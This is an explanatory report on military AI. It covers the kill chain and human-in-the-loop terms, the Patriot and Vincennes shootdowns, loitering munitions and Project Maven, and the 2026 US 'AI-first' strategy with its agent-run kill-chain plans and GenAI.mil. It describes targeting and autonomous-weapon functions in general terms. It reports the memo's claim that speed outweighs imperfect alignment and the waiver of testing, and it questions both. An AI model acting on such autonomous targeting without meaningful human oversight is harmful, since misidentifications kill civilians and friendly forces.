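# Military AI in Routine Use and the Newer Systems Major Powers Are Fielding

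## How an attack is decided, and where AI enters

Military AI is software that performs military tasks that used to need human perception or judgment, such as picking a vehicle out of a photograph or ranking targets. American warships have for decades carried the Phalanx, a gun that can search for an incoming missile, track it, fire at it and check whether the missile was destroyed, all without a person's help. The US Navy describes it as the only deployed gun of its class that can do all of this by itself. A more recent example is the Maven Smart System, the main AI-enabled command and targeting software used by US forces. It helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran that began in February 2026, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

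The gun fires on its own, but it guards a small patch of sky where nearly anything flying fast towards the ship is a threat. Maven, built by the data company Palantir, doesn't fire weapons, and a person orders the strike. But its users choose among targets across a whole country, many of them close to civilians. Both systems are called "AI", but that label doesn't help decide which deserves more worry, and the answer isn't obvious.

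### Automation, machine learning and autonomy

In automation, a machine follows a procedure that a programmer wrote in advance, such as firing at any object that closes on the ship faster than a certain speed and on a course to hit it. Machine learning replaces the written rule with training. Developers give a program many labelled examples, such as pictures of trucks and of other things, and the program adjusts its internal settings until its answers match the labels, so nobody has to write down what a truck looks like. This helps with messy images but makes errors harder to foresee when a new image differs from the training pictures. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces this change in software that advises decision-makers, which ran on intricate decision trees in the 1970s and now increasingly learns from data. A large language model is a machine-learning program,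 trained on very large amounts of text, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the US military's definitions depend on the operator's role and hardly at all on technical sophistication. An anti-personnel mine therefore qualifies, since it explodes when someone steps on it. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations gives that example in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026). The mine contains no AI, but whoever lays it has the same problem as the operator of a modern autonomous weapon, who, according to the Turkish outlet Anews, may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where.

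Many drones are not autonomous, because a pilot steers them by video until they hit. With a loitering munition (an expendable armed drone that waits over an area for a target), either the operator or onboard software may choose the target. The same is true of a swarm, a group of drones that coordinate with one another instead of each needing a pilot.

A decision-support system gathers and ranks information or proposes actions, and leaves the decision to a person. Senior US officials describe Maven in those terms, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The line between such systems and weapons is disputed. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, argue that software which fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and directs drones should itself count as a weapon. They start from the US definition, which covers any system that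 can select and engage targets without an operator, whether or not it flies. They expect software that commands drones to meet that definition soon, while officials go on reading the rules as if they applied only to the drone.

The argument holds for software that gives the order itself. Maven isn't an autonomous weapon today, because a user still orders the strike. But only that approval separates it from one, and a designer could remove the approval without changing the rest of the software. Loose vocabulary makes this harder to see. Just Security, a law and policy journal, complains that people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" weapons, which differ in the role a person has in approving a strike.

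### The kill chain

Armed forces divide an attack into six steps, which they call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The wording goes back to an October 1996 speech by Gen. Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, which is recounted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). Fogleman predicted that by about 2025 it would be possible to find, fix or track, and target anything that moves on the earth's surface. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* sets out what has to happen at each step. Suppose a surveillance drone's camera passes over a truck on a road behind enemy lines.

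In the find step, someone has to notice the truck. Commanders tell their staff beforehand what to look for and where, and anything found at this step is only a candidate for a closer look. Software is useful here because armies collect far more video than their people can watch. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's imagery. Automatic target recognition, software that detects and classifies objects of military interest in sensor data, can do the first pass. In Maven, it puts a yellow box around the truck on the user's screen.

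In the fix step, the staff establish exactly where the truck is. They determine whether it is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type of vehicle it is and, if possible, what its driver intends. They may turn a second sensor on it. Software can overlay radar returns, intercepted signals and pictures on a single map; US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A camera can show the type of truck but may not show whether it carries rockets or flour. The US Air Force cautions in its doctrine that people mostly cannot observe a target's function directly and have to infer it, sometimes with a good deal of speculation.

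Tracking means keeping the sensors on the truck as it drives. If it disappears under trees, the staff may have to fix its position again or even find it again, since the truck that comes out could be a different one. Software can follow an object through a video. Analysts can also play the recording backwards to learn which depot the truck came from.

The decision to attack is made in the target step. Staff check the truck against the no-strike list and the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when and how troops may use force), estimate the harm to civilians, pick a weapon and obtain approval. This can be the slowest step because it involves so many tasks. Maven's recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons for the strike, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to reach the truck. A language model can also draft possible courses of action, according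 to a former Maven technology chief cited by CSIS.

In the engage step, a crew receives the order and attacks. Software may help through terminal guidance, which steers a drone or missile over the last stretch to its target and matters most when jamming cuts the radio link. Two such attacks can look alike from the ground but differ in whether a human chose the target. If the pilot locked the drone on to a truck before the link was lost, a human made the choice and the software only finishes the flight. But if the drone loses its link first and then picks a truck, its software has taken over the fix and target steps too.

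In the assessment step, staff use sensors to examine the target after the strike and decide whether to strike again. Maven displays the video to its user. On the Phalanx, this step is automatic.

This process can take days or minutes. Air Force planners usually spend 72 to 96 hours preparing the order for one day of missions against targets they know in advance. A target that turns up during the day, like the truck, has to go through the same steps, sometimes within minutes, so the staff save time by working on several steps at once. Fast attacks predate the present wave of AI. Benitez (2017) recalls in *It's About Time* that someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood at about 2 p.m. on April 7, 2003. A B-1 bomber changed course at 2:48 and had bombed the site by 3 p.m. American soldiers captured Saddam alive that December, so either the sighting was false or he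 had left before the bombing. A quicker bomber would have helped only if he had been there and left.

According to U.S. Air Force doctrine, a shorter decision cycle brings more risk, because staff have less time to coordinate and may send whatever munition is already in the air instead of the one that suits the target. The dangers it lists include friendly fire, harm to non-combatants and breaches of the law of war. Commanders have to weigh these against the danger of letting the target go, since it may then kill their own soldiers. A case for slowing down therefore has to account for the military value of speed.

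### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the attack goes ahead unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the attack or can stop it.

These labels describe what a person is allowed to do, which can differ greatly from what the person does. An officer who approves a proposal every few seconds is in the loop, but may well exercise less judgment than one who is on the loop, watching a single gun with a hand on the switch. One reason for this difference is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which Wood and colleagues list among the common objections to decision-support software. A drone can also change category in mid-flight, when jamming cuts its link to the operator and the software continues without one.

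Governments differ in how firmly they commit to the labels. France holds that a human must stay in the decision-making loop. The US Department of Defense asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the department's policy had never used the phrase "human in the loop".

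### Three rules of the law of war

The law of war applies to an attack whatever weapon carries it out. The first relevant rule, distinction, requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The U.S. Air Force gives the example of a house, which is off limits until the enemy turns it into a command post or a fighting position. Whether the house is a military objective depends on how people are using it, which can change in an afternoon while its entry in a target database stays the same.

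Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. An armoured vehicle parked at a school is a lawful target, but the commander still has to judge whether the advantage of destroying it there, with the munition at hand, justifies the harm the blast may do to people nearby. Software can count the people in an image, but the military advantage is how much the loss of that vehicle would help the campaign, which no sensor records.

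Armies must also take precautions in attack, meaning feasible steps to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a weapon or time of attack that will do less damage, and calling off the attack if the facts change. What is feasible depends heavily on the time available. Speed affects this rule most directly, because a staff with three days can make checks that a staff with three minutes cannot.

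### What to ask of any system

The word "AI" covers both a gun and a planning tool, so asking the same few questions about each system is more useful than relying on the label.

Strike totals are a poor guide to how much time a person has for each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours comes to one every 86 seconds, but several teams can work at once. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* also notes that on that first day US forces were working through a target list that Central Command had kept for a long time. A better measure would be how many minutes of human attention each target received.

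The consequences of an AI error depend on which steps of the kill chain the software takes over. A mistake by software that only finds trucks may waste an analyst's morning, but if the software also fixes their location and engages them, the same mistake can kill the driver of a misidentified bread van. If the label is wrong at the find step, everyone at later steps works from it until somebody goes back to the picture.

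Checking a proposed attack requires seeing the evidence behind it. An officer who sees only a box on a map and a ranked list of aircraft can refuse the proposal but has little basis for doing so. Stopping an attack requires a working communications link, enough time, and the authority to intervene.

### Where the evidence comes from

Manufacturers have a commercial reason to exaggerate how autonomous their products are. In their CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande write that, despite the "marketing noise", nobody has fielded a drone with true autonomy from start to finish, but they later write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. If specialists use the term this inconsistently, its use in a sales brochure deserves little trust. Wood and colleagues find that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny. Even the CSIS explainer on Maven relies in part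 on unpublished Palantir documents. It asserts that the software speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, and as support it gives a figure for how much work a small staff can do, but no figure for how often the targets were right.

Armed forces have reason to understate the software's role, especially after a strike has gone wrong, when they can say that a commander decided and the software only assisted. They also classify the details. The Pentagon and Palantir both declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the Iran war, according to Al-Monitor (2026), and Wood and colleagues concede that any discussion of the more secret systems involves educated guesswork. Budgets, contracts and doctrine are more reliable evidence, but they show what an army has bought and how it means to fight, which may differ from what its crews do under pressure. Auditors can see records that outsiders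 never see, but they tend to examine programmes and procedures, and seldom a particular strike.

Frontline video of a drone hitting a truck rarely shows whether a person or software chose the target. Anews says more generally that public information often leaves the human role in an attack unclear. If a captured drone has a camera and a capable processor, it may have been able to choose a target, but this doesn't show whether its crew had switched that function on.

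Experiments avoid the secrecy problem because the experimenter knows the right answer and can count how often people catch the machine's mistakes. But the participants are seldom real targeting crews, and they know that nobody will die if they get it wrong. War games and simulations add an enemy, but their outcomes depend on rules that the designers wrote.

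## Service records of the military AI that has become routine

Militaries routinely used weapons that find and attack targets by themselves long before the present wave of AI. The fullest public survey of them, *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), covered 381 military systems with some autonomous function as of April 2017, some in service and others still in development. Software helped with targeting in 154 of them. Of these, 49 could attack without an operator's direct involvement, mostly to protect ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles. In another 50, a person decided whether to fire. SIPRI could not establish which of these two groups another 31 belonged to, and the remaining 24 were unarmed, with one possible exception.

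The survey is nine years old, and it counts types of system, so a gun on two ships counts the same as a gun on two hundred. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022), from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, describes ten examples instead of repeating the count, and reports that nearly every country with a substantial arms industry is adding autonomous functions to its products.

Older systems offer more evidence than newer ones because they have been in service long enough to fail. When a failure kills allied airmen or civilians on a passenger plane, governments hold inquiries and publish at least part of the findings. The public mostly has to rely on the armed forces that own the equipment for evidence of its successes.

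### Planning, maintenance and flight safety

Much of the routine software does not control weapons. In late 1990 American planners had to move forces from Europe to Saudi Arabia for the war against Iraq. A plan for such a move can fail because, for example, forty shiploads of vehicles are due at a port that can unload ten. Engineers built a prototype of the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) in eight weeks, and the US military began using it in 1991. It combined databases with scheduling software so that planners could quickly check whether a plan was feasible, change it and check again.

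DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, claimed that DART alone had paid back 30 years of its spending on AI. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) repeats the claim with the word "allegedly". The caution is fair, because DARPA had funded DART and was in effect defending its own budget. Those 30 years also included most of the Strategic Computing Initiative, a billion-dollar program with a much larger aim than DART's. It tried to build general machine intelligence, and DARPA ended it in 1993 without success.

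Predictive maintenance is similarly modest. Sensors on an engine record data such as vibration and temperature, and a program trained on earlier breakdowns estimates which part will fail next, so that mechanics can replace it in time. Maas and colleagues count this among the easy gains that armed forces are pursuing in practice, whatever they promise in their strategy papers. Outsiders can't easily tell how well it works. SIPRI found 42 systems that could manage some part of their own condition, and those that could diagnose faults seemed to catch only very basic ones. SIPRI suspected that sales brochures and press articles mostly leave such functions out.

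Automatic ground-collision avoidance software can take control of a fighter jet from its pilot. The US Air Force began installing it on F-16s in 2014. The software continually compares the jet's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the jet is about to pass the last point at which it could still pull up, the software rolls the wings level, puts the jet into a climb and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 it recovered the jet of a student pilot who had blacked out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the Air Force credits it with saving several other lives.

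Hardly anyone objects to this software acting without permission. A false alarm spoils a manoeuvre, but a missed danger kills the pilot, so it makes sense for the software to act when the danger is uncertain. This reasoning doesn't carry over directly to weapons, because a false alarm there can also kill.

### A ship's gun and its time budget

A ship at sea can see a low-flying missile only once it has come over the horizon. The distance depends on the height of the radar antenna and the height of the missile:

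d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

Here d is in kilometres and the two heights are in metres. The constant would be about 3.57 for eyesight, but it is slightly higher for radar because the atmosphere bends radar waves downwards. With an antenna at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, d is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km. A missile covers that distance in about 92 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and in about 31 seconds at 900 metres per second.

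| Height of radar | Horizon for a missile at 5 m | Time at 300 m/s | Time at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m (ship's mast) | 28 km | 92 seconds | 31 seconds |
| 40 m (mast twice as high) | 35 km | 118 seconds | 39 seconds |
| 9,000 m (radar aircraft) | 400 km | 22 minutes | 7 minutes |

These are upper limits, because a radar may not detect a small missile the moment it clears the horizon, especially at 400 km. Doubling the mast's height gains only about eight seconds against the faster missile. A warning from an aircraft could gain minutes if the ship has a working link to that aircraft.

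The Phalanx is a ship's last line of defence and has only seconds to act. When its radar detects an object, the computer applies three tests, according to SIPRI: whether the object is getting closer, whether it would hit the ship if it stayed on its present path, and whether its speed is between lower and upper limits that the crew can adjust by hand.

None of these tests identifies the object. Larger air-defence systems often use "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a code, but guns of this type seldom have it. A friendly aircraft that flew straight at the ship at the right speed could therefore pass all three tests. If several objects pass, the gun fires at the most imminent threat first.

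Then it fires. The radar follows both the target and the stream of bullets, and the computer corrects the aim until the two meet. If the gun is effective out to 1.5 km, say, the slower missile spends five seconds inside that distance and the faster one less than two.

The operator can abort the attack at any point, but against a fast missile he has at most half a minute and often little information beyond the radar data the computer has already used. The captain makes the more useful decision earlier, when choosing whether to switch the gun to automatic. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors while the ship's Phalanx was on standby. In January 2024 a cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement came within about a mile of the destroyer USS *Gravely* before the ship's Phalanx shot it down, according to US officials.

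Maas and colleagues note that dozens of countries have guns like the Phalanx on their ships. The US military uses a land variant, the Centurion, only against projectiles in the air, while a Phalanx at sea may also fire at fast attack boats. SIPRI attributes this difference mainly to the greater risk of hitting the wrong target on land.

### Aegis, Patriot and Iron Dome

Larger air-defence systems follow the same sequence with missiles instead of bullets. The principle dates from the Second World War, when Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Laboratory developed the Mark 56, the first automatic air-defence system. According to SIPRI, at least 89 countries had automatic air defences by 2017, and 63 of them had more than one type. Britain's Rapier took six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile.

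Most such systems have a human-in-the-loop mode, in which a person must approve each engagement, and a human-on-the-loop mode, in which the system engages on its own unless a person stops it. Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, can attack as well as defend, but crews reserve its fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. The choice of mode for Patriot, a US-built system that defends bases and cities, depends on the threat and how soon it will arrive.

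The computer in Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, estimates where a rocket will land and may suggest letting it fall if nothing of value is there, which saves money and missiles. Israel's military usually claims that the system stops about 90 per cent of the rockets it engages, not counting those it lets fall.

Patriot's history shows why claims of this kind need outside checks. After the 1991 Gulf War, congressional and independent analysts concluded that it might have missed every Iraqi Scud missile it fired at, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The Pentagon then spent $3 billion on improvements, and in the 2003 invasion of Iraq it reported nine successes out of nine. The evidence was better this time. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, found that data from other sensors confirmed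 eight of the interceptions, and it judged the ninth a probable success. None of the nine Iraqi missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the same weeks, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The first was a British Tornado, one of a pair returning from Iraq early on 23 March, local time. It had just begun its descent to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait.

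The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British inquiry's findings. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions. The crew's screen showed the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, received no answer and fired, killing both men in the Tornado instantly.

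The computer had applied its rules correctly, but the rules were too loose. Programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met the criteria. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on what Iraq was known to have. An unanswered IFF query also counted towards a hostile classification. This is weak evidence, because IFF can only confirm that an aircraft is friendly, and one that doesn't reply may just have a broken transponder. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely caused by a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit.

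The crew had little information with which to correct the computer. A Patriot screen shows the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. The crew could send the encrypted IFF query, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado.

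The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army training site, gives three minutes, but for the longer interval from the aircraft's classification to its destruction, so both figures may be correct. According to FlightGlobal, the operators were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and had shot down a real Iraqi missile the day before. The army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

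The two governments stressed different causes. US Central Command cited the failed transponder and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under the existing rules, without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, along with the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the training, the missing links and the planning of air routes. The British account is more convincing, because one failed transponder should not be enough to get an aircraft shot down. The board's work took a year, partly because British systems could not read the format of the American technical data, according to the UK Parliament's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*.

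Early in April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The pilot, Nathan White, died instantly (The Register, 2004). In a third incident, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American fighter, whose pilot took the battery for an enemy missile site and bombed the radar (Fox News, *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*).

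The Defense Science Board explained the pattern by the ratio of coalition flights to enemy missiles. In 30 days the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. If the software mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for an enemy missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and a crew that trusted every alarm would be wrong almost a third of the time. The Patriots' eleven known targets were the nine missiles and the two friendly aircraft. The board judged that largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

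The British commander who reviewed the inquiry called for an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning that would work in every kind of failure. The ministry reported in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. The American panel asked for more operator control over Patriot, supported by new software, displays and training, and for safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also wanted repairs to the encrypted IFF mode, which had been known for years to perform poorly in exercises. US forces have since replaced that mode. But the panel's full report is classified, and the United States decided in 2011 not to buy Patriot's planned successor. It is hard to tell from public documents how much more control operators now have.

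### The *Vincennes*

An American crew made the opposite mistake on 3 July 1988, when the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The airliner was climbing in a civilian air corridor. The ship's Aegis system had measured the climb correctly, but the crew believed that a fighter was descending towards them.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a review by Adm. William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The captain had less than five minutes to decide, and the aircraft did not answer his radio warnings.

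The first error came from the IFF equipment. It picked up replies from a set distance, which an operator had to adjust by hand as an aircraft moved. He had set it to the distance of the airfield, so it may have picked up another aircraft's reply, in a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He announced an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room disputed the identification.

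Twenty to 30 seconds before the captain's decision, a crew member called out that the aircraft's altitude was falling. Three others believed the same, and the investigators never found out why. The officers could not check this on their large screens, which did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The captain ordered two missiles launched when the airliner was nine miles away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*.

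Crowe argued that none of these errors had been decisive. In his view, better information would probably not have changed the outcome, because an attacker could also transmit a civilian code, fly in a civilian corridor or attack from that altitude. He placed the main blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. He was hardly a detached judge. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* shows that he had himself given the public a wrong account of the plane's speed, height and route. His argument also has the troubling implication, apparently unintended, that almost nothing on the screens could have cleared the airliner after the crew had marked it "unidentified assumed hostile", because any sign of innocence could be a disguise.

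The Navy disciplined nobody. The defence secretary announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crowe also wanted a senior officer to confirm important reports, especially any that changed the understanding of the situation just before firing.

The crew of the *Vincennes* would have had the aircraft's altitude right if they had trusted the computer more, but the battery crew in Kuwait might have spared the Tornado if they had trusted theirs less. A general instruction to trust or doubt the machine therefore cannot prevent both accidents. The crew in Kuwait needed information from outside the battery, and the crew of the *Vincennes* needed a display that clearly showed when an aircraft was climbing.

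### Anti-radar munitions and drone video

Some autonomous weapons in routine use search for targets. Israel developed one of these, the Harpy loitering munition, after successfully attacking air defences with missiles and decoy drones in its 1982 war in Lebanon. The Harpy flies to an area chosen before launch, switches on a sensor that detects radar transmissions, and dives on a radar that matches its programmed targets, without needing human approval for the attack. If it finds no target, it normally destroys itself.

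Israel has exported the Harpy and similar weapons to many countries. Yet SIPRI found only four loitering munitions in service that could find and attack a target entirely on their own, all of them Israeli. Germany, Britain and the United States had started similar projects but cancelled them, partly because of cost and technical problems and partly because autonomous targeting was controversial. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times.

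The public combat record is limited. Azerbaijan used the Harop, a later model, in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016 and hit six Armenian targets, including air defences and a bus full of volunteers. Its operators reportedly kept control of each attack, so the episode shows little about how the autonomous mode performs. It does suggest that crews reserve that mode for radars because a radar can be identified by its transmissions, while a bus full of volunteers looks like any other bus.

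The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to analyse drone video, taking on the harder problem of telling military vehicles from civilian ones in a picture. Since the 1970s, target-recognition software had compared sensor data with stored templates of tanks, aircraft or submarines, and it did badly in poor weather or against a cluttered background. One drone's sea-search software could only distinguish water from anything else. Maven's developers instead used machine learning to mark vehicles, buildings and people for an analyst to examine. SIPRI wrote that same year that machine learning for target recognition was still confined to research.

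Google supplied some of the technology for Project Maven. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter opposing the work, which led Google to announce in June that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Other companies continued the work, and the project grew into the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon has published little about how often the early software was right.

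### Defensive, narrow and supervised

Many people who want limits on autonomous weapons are not troubled by the older ones. Stop Killer Robots describes these as mostly defensive, often fixed in place with the operator nearby, and able to attack only certain kinds of target. SIPRI expected most governments and experts to see no problem with them. The argument is strong, because a gun that fires only at objects about to hit its own ship can harm few bystanders, and sailors on the *Stark* died while such a gun was on standby.

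Defensive weapons can still endanger friendly forces and civilians. The crews that destroyed the Tornado and the airliner both believed that they were defending themselves. Patriot batteries in Iraq had no assigned role against aircraft, but the self-defence rule allowed the crew to fire. The rules on the *Vincennes* reflected the attack on the *Stark*, after which commanders received clearer authority to act before anyone had shot at them. An aircraft returning to base may also fly towards the battery that guards it, and a defensive system treats that approach as a threat.

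A narrow set of targets matters more, but how narrow it must be depends on what else is nearby. A landmine has about the simplest trigger possible, a weight within a certain range, and still kills civilians because they walk where soldiers walk. Patriot's definition of a missile might have been harmless with no aircraft nearby. At sea, far from airports and fishing boats, crude tests of speed and direction can be good enough. SIPRI notes that the software of the time could not detect whether civilians surrounded a target, so the people who deploy such a weapon have to choose a place where that limitation does little harm.

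Human supervision failed in both accidents, even though people made the decision to fire. The Patriot crew had the authority to refuse but little basis for doing so. The *Vincennes* crew fired despite having accurate data and many officers in the room. A supervisor is useful if he has time to doubt an alarm, a separate source of information, and training on false alarms as well as real ones, because soldiers who have only practised firing will probably fire. The Patriot crew's training had neglected false alarms.

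How long the weapon stays active also matters. A captain can switch a Phalanx to automatic for a few minutes when he knows what is in the sky around him. The newer version of the Harpy can loiter for nine hours, so whoever launches it has to predict what will be next to a radar up to nine hours later.

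## What official documents show the United States is fielding

There have been few public inquiries like those that followed the Patriot shootdowns into the AI systems that American forces have adopted since about 2022. Public information about these systems comes largely from documents that officials write to give orders, request money from Congress or answer its auditors. These documents rarely include error rates and contain very little about how often troops use a system or what its operator does.

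Such papers also make it easy to mistake a plan for existing equipment. A system is "in use" only if officials report that personnel already work with it. It is "in testing" if engineers or troops are still developing it or trying it out, and "announced" if only a plan or an order exists so far.

### The "AI-first" strategy

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The order came in a six-page strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense. Hegseth set up seven "pace-setting projects". Each has a single leader who reports progress every month and had to show users a first result within six months, by early July. Only one of the seven, the chatbot service GenAI.mil, was already in use that January. The other six had only been announced, and the memo doesn't show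 whether any of them met the deadline.

Hegseth describes Swarm Forge as a competition in which elite combat units and technology developers try out new ways of fighting with and against AI, and the Pentagon expands the ones that work.

Through Agent Network, Hegseth wants to use AI agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that is given a goal and works towards it in steps. It takes an action, such as searching a database, reads the result and picks the next action. If a surveillance drone spots a truck behind enemy lines, one agent might collect other sensor reports on the truck, a second might look up which aircraft have enough fuel and the right bombs, and a third might draft the strike order. The phrase "kill chain execution" could describe a system in which a person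 checks every result, only the finished order, or nothing at all.

The word "human" occurs once in the strategy's unclassified text, in a quotation about "human flourishing", and readers can't learn from that text which decisions people would still make. This doesn't prove that Hegseth wants people out of the loop, because the Pentagon has a separate policy on autonomous weapons and the strategy has a classified annex.

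Three of the remaining projects also serve combat or intelligence. Ender's Foundry is meant to speed up simulations. Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". That seems implausible for anything that has to be built in a factory, though new software for an existing jammer might be ready that quickly. Project Grant is meant to replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure with interpretable results", but the meaning of that phrase is unclear. Enterprise Agents, the last of the seven, brings agents to office work.

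In the strategy, Hegseth writes of "adversaries" and of a "race" driven by the pace of American commercial AI. He doesn't name China, although commentators often attribute the hurry to rivalry with it. He believes that the United States is ahead and has to build on its lead. He concludes that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the AI field's term for how closely a system's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend.

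He gives no evidence for that comparison, and it can't hold for every task. If a chatbot writes clumsy travel orders, an office loses little by adopting it early and correcting the text. But a program that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier may do harm that a later update can't undo. The best argument for Hegseth's position is that commercial models improve so fast that a military with a three-year approval process would always be using obsolete ones, and that soldiers find faults a committee would miss.

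The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sees less conflict between speed and care. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, says the Pentagon adopted its "Responsible AI" approach partly to get AI into use faster, since troops hesitate to use a tool they don't trust.

Hegseth also made any office that refuses to share data with the Pentagon's chief AI office justify the refusal to a more senior official within seven days. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute, and Hegseth lists testing and certification among the areas where such barriers arise. New commercial models should reach the troops within 30 days of their public release. That leaves little time to test a model, and the results for the previous version may no longer apply. Units must also relearn where the model tends to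 go wrong.

Under the strategy, project leaders report how quickly they deploy systems, and future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and on its effect on missions. Hegseth also asks for benchmarks of "model objectivity", but he does not ask for a count of mistakes in the field.

The chief AI office that oversees this work became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, with the mission of an "SI-First" military, according to Soldier Systems Daily (2026). Its existing programmes, including support for the Maven Smart System, continued as before.

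### Language models in the office and on classified networks

GenAI.mil gives military and civilian staff access to commercial language models, beginning in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* cites figures from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, of 80,000 users that month and 1.5 million by June 2026. The June figure would be 43 per cent of a workforce of 3.5 million, or half of the three million people Hegseth mentions.

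A count of users is weak evidence of how much a system is used, because someone who logged in once may count the same as someone who works with it all day. Officials also have a reason to count generously, since Hegseth has tied funding to usage.

Michael must send Congress a report every year. He said that he could load the relevant papers into the system and get a draft in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time, according to Fortune (2026). Congress required about 1,400 reports from the Pentagon in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. If the system saved 195 hours on each, the total would be about 273,000 hours a year, or the work of about 130 full-time employees, which is a welcome but small saving in a department of three million people.

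The time saved also depends on how carefully someone checks the draft. A language model produces fluent text whether or not the papers support it, so a checker has to go back to the papers to find unsupported sentences, which takes up some of that time. People under pressure may skip this check. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, said in April that he had told a short-staffed team with a report due to Congress to "use GenAI.mil, do the best you can".

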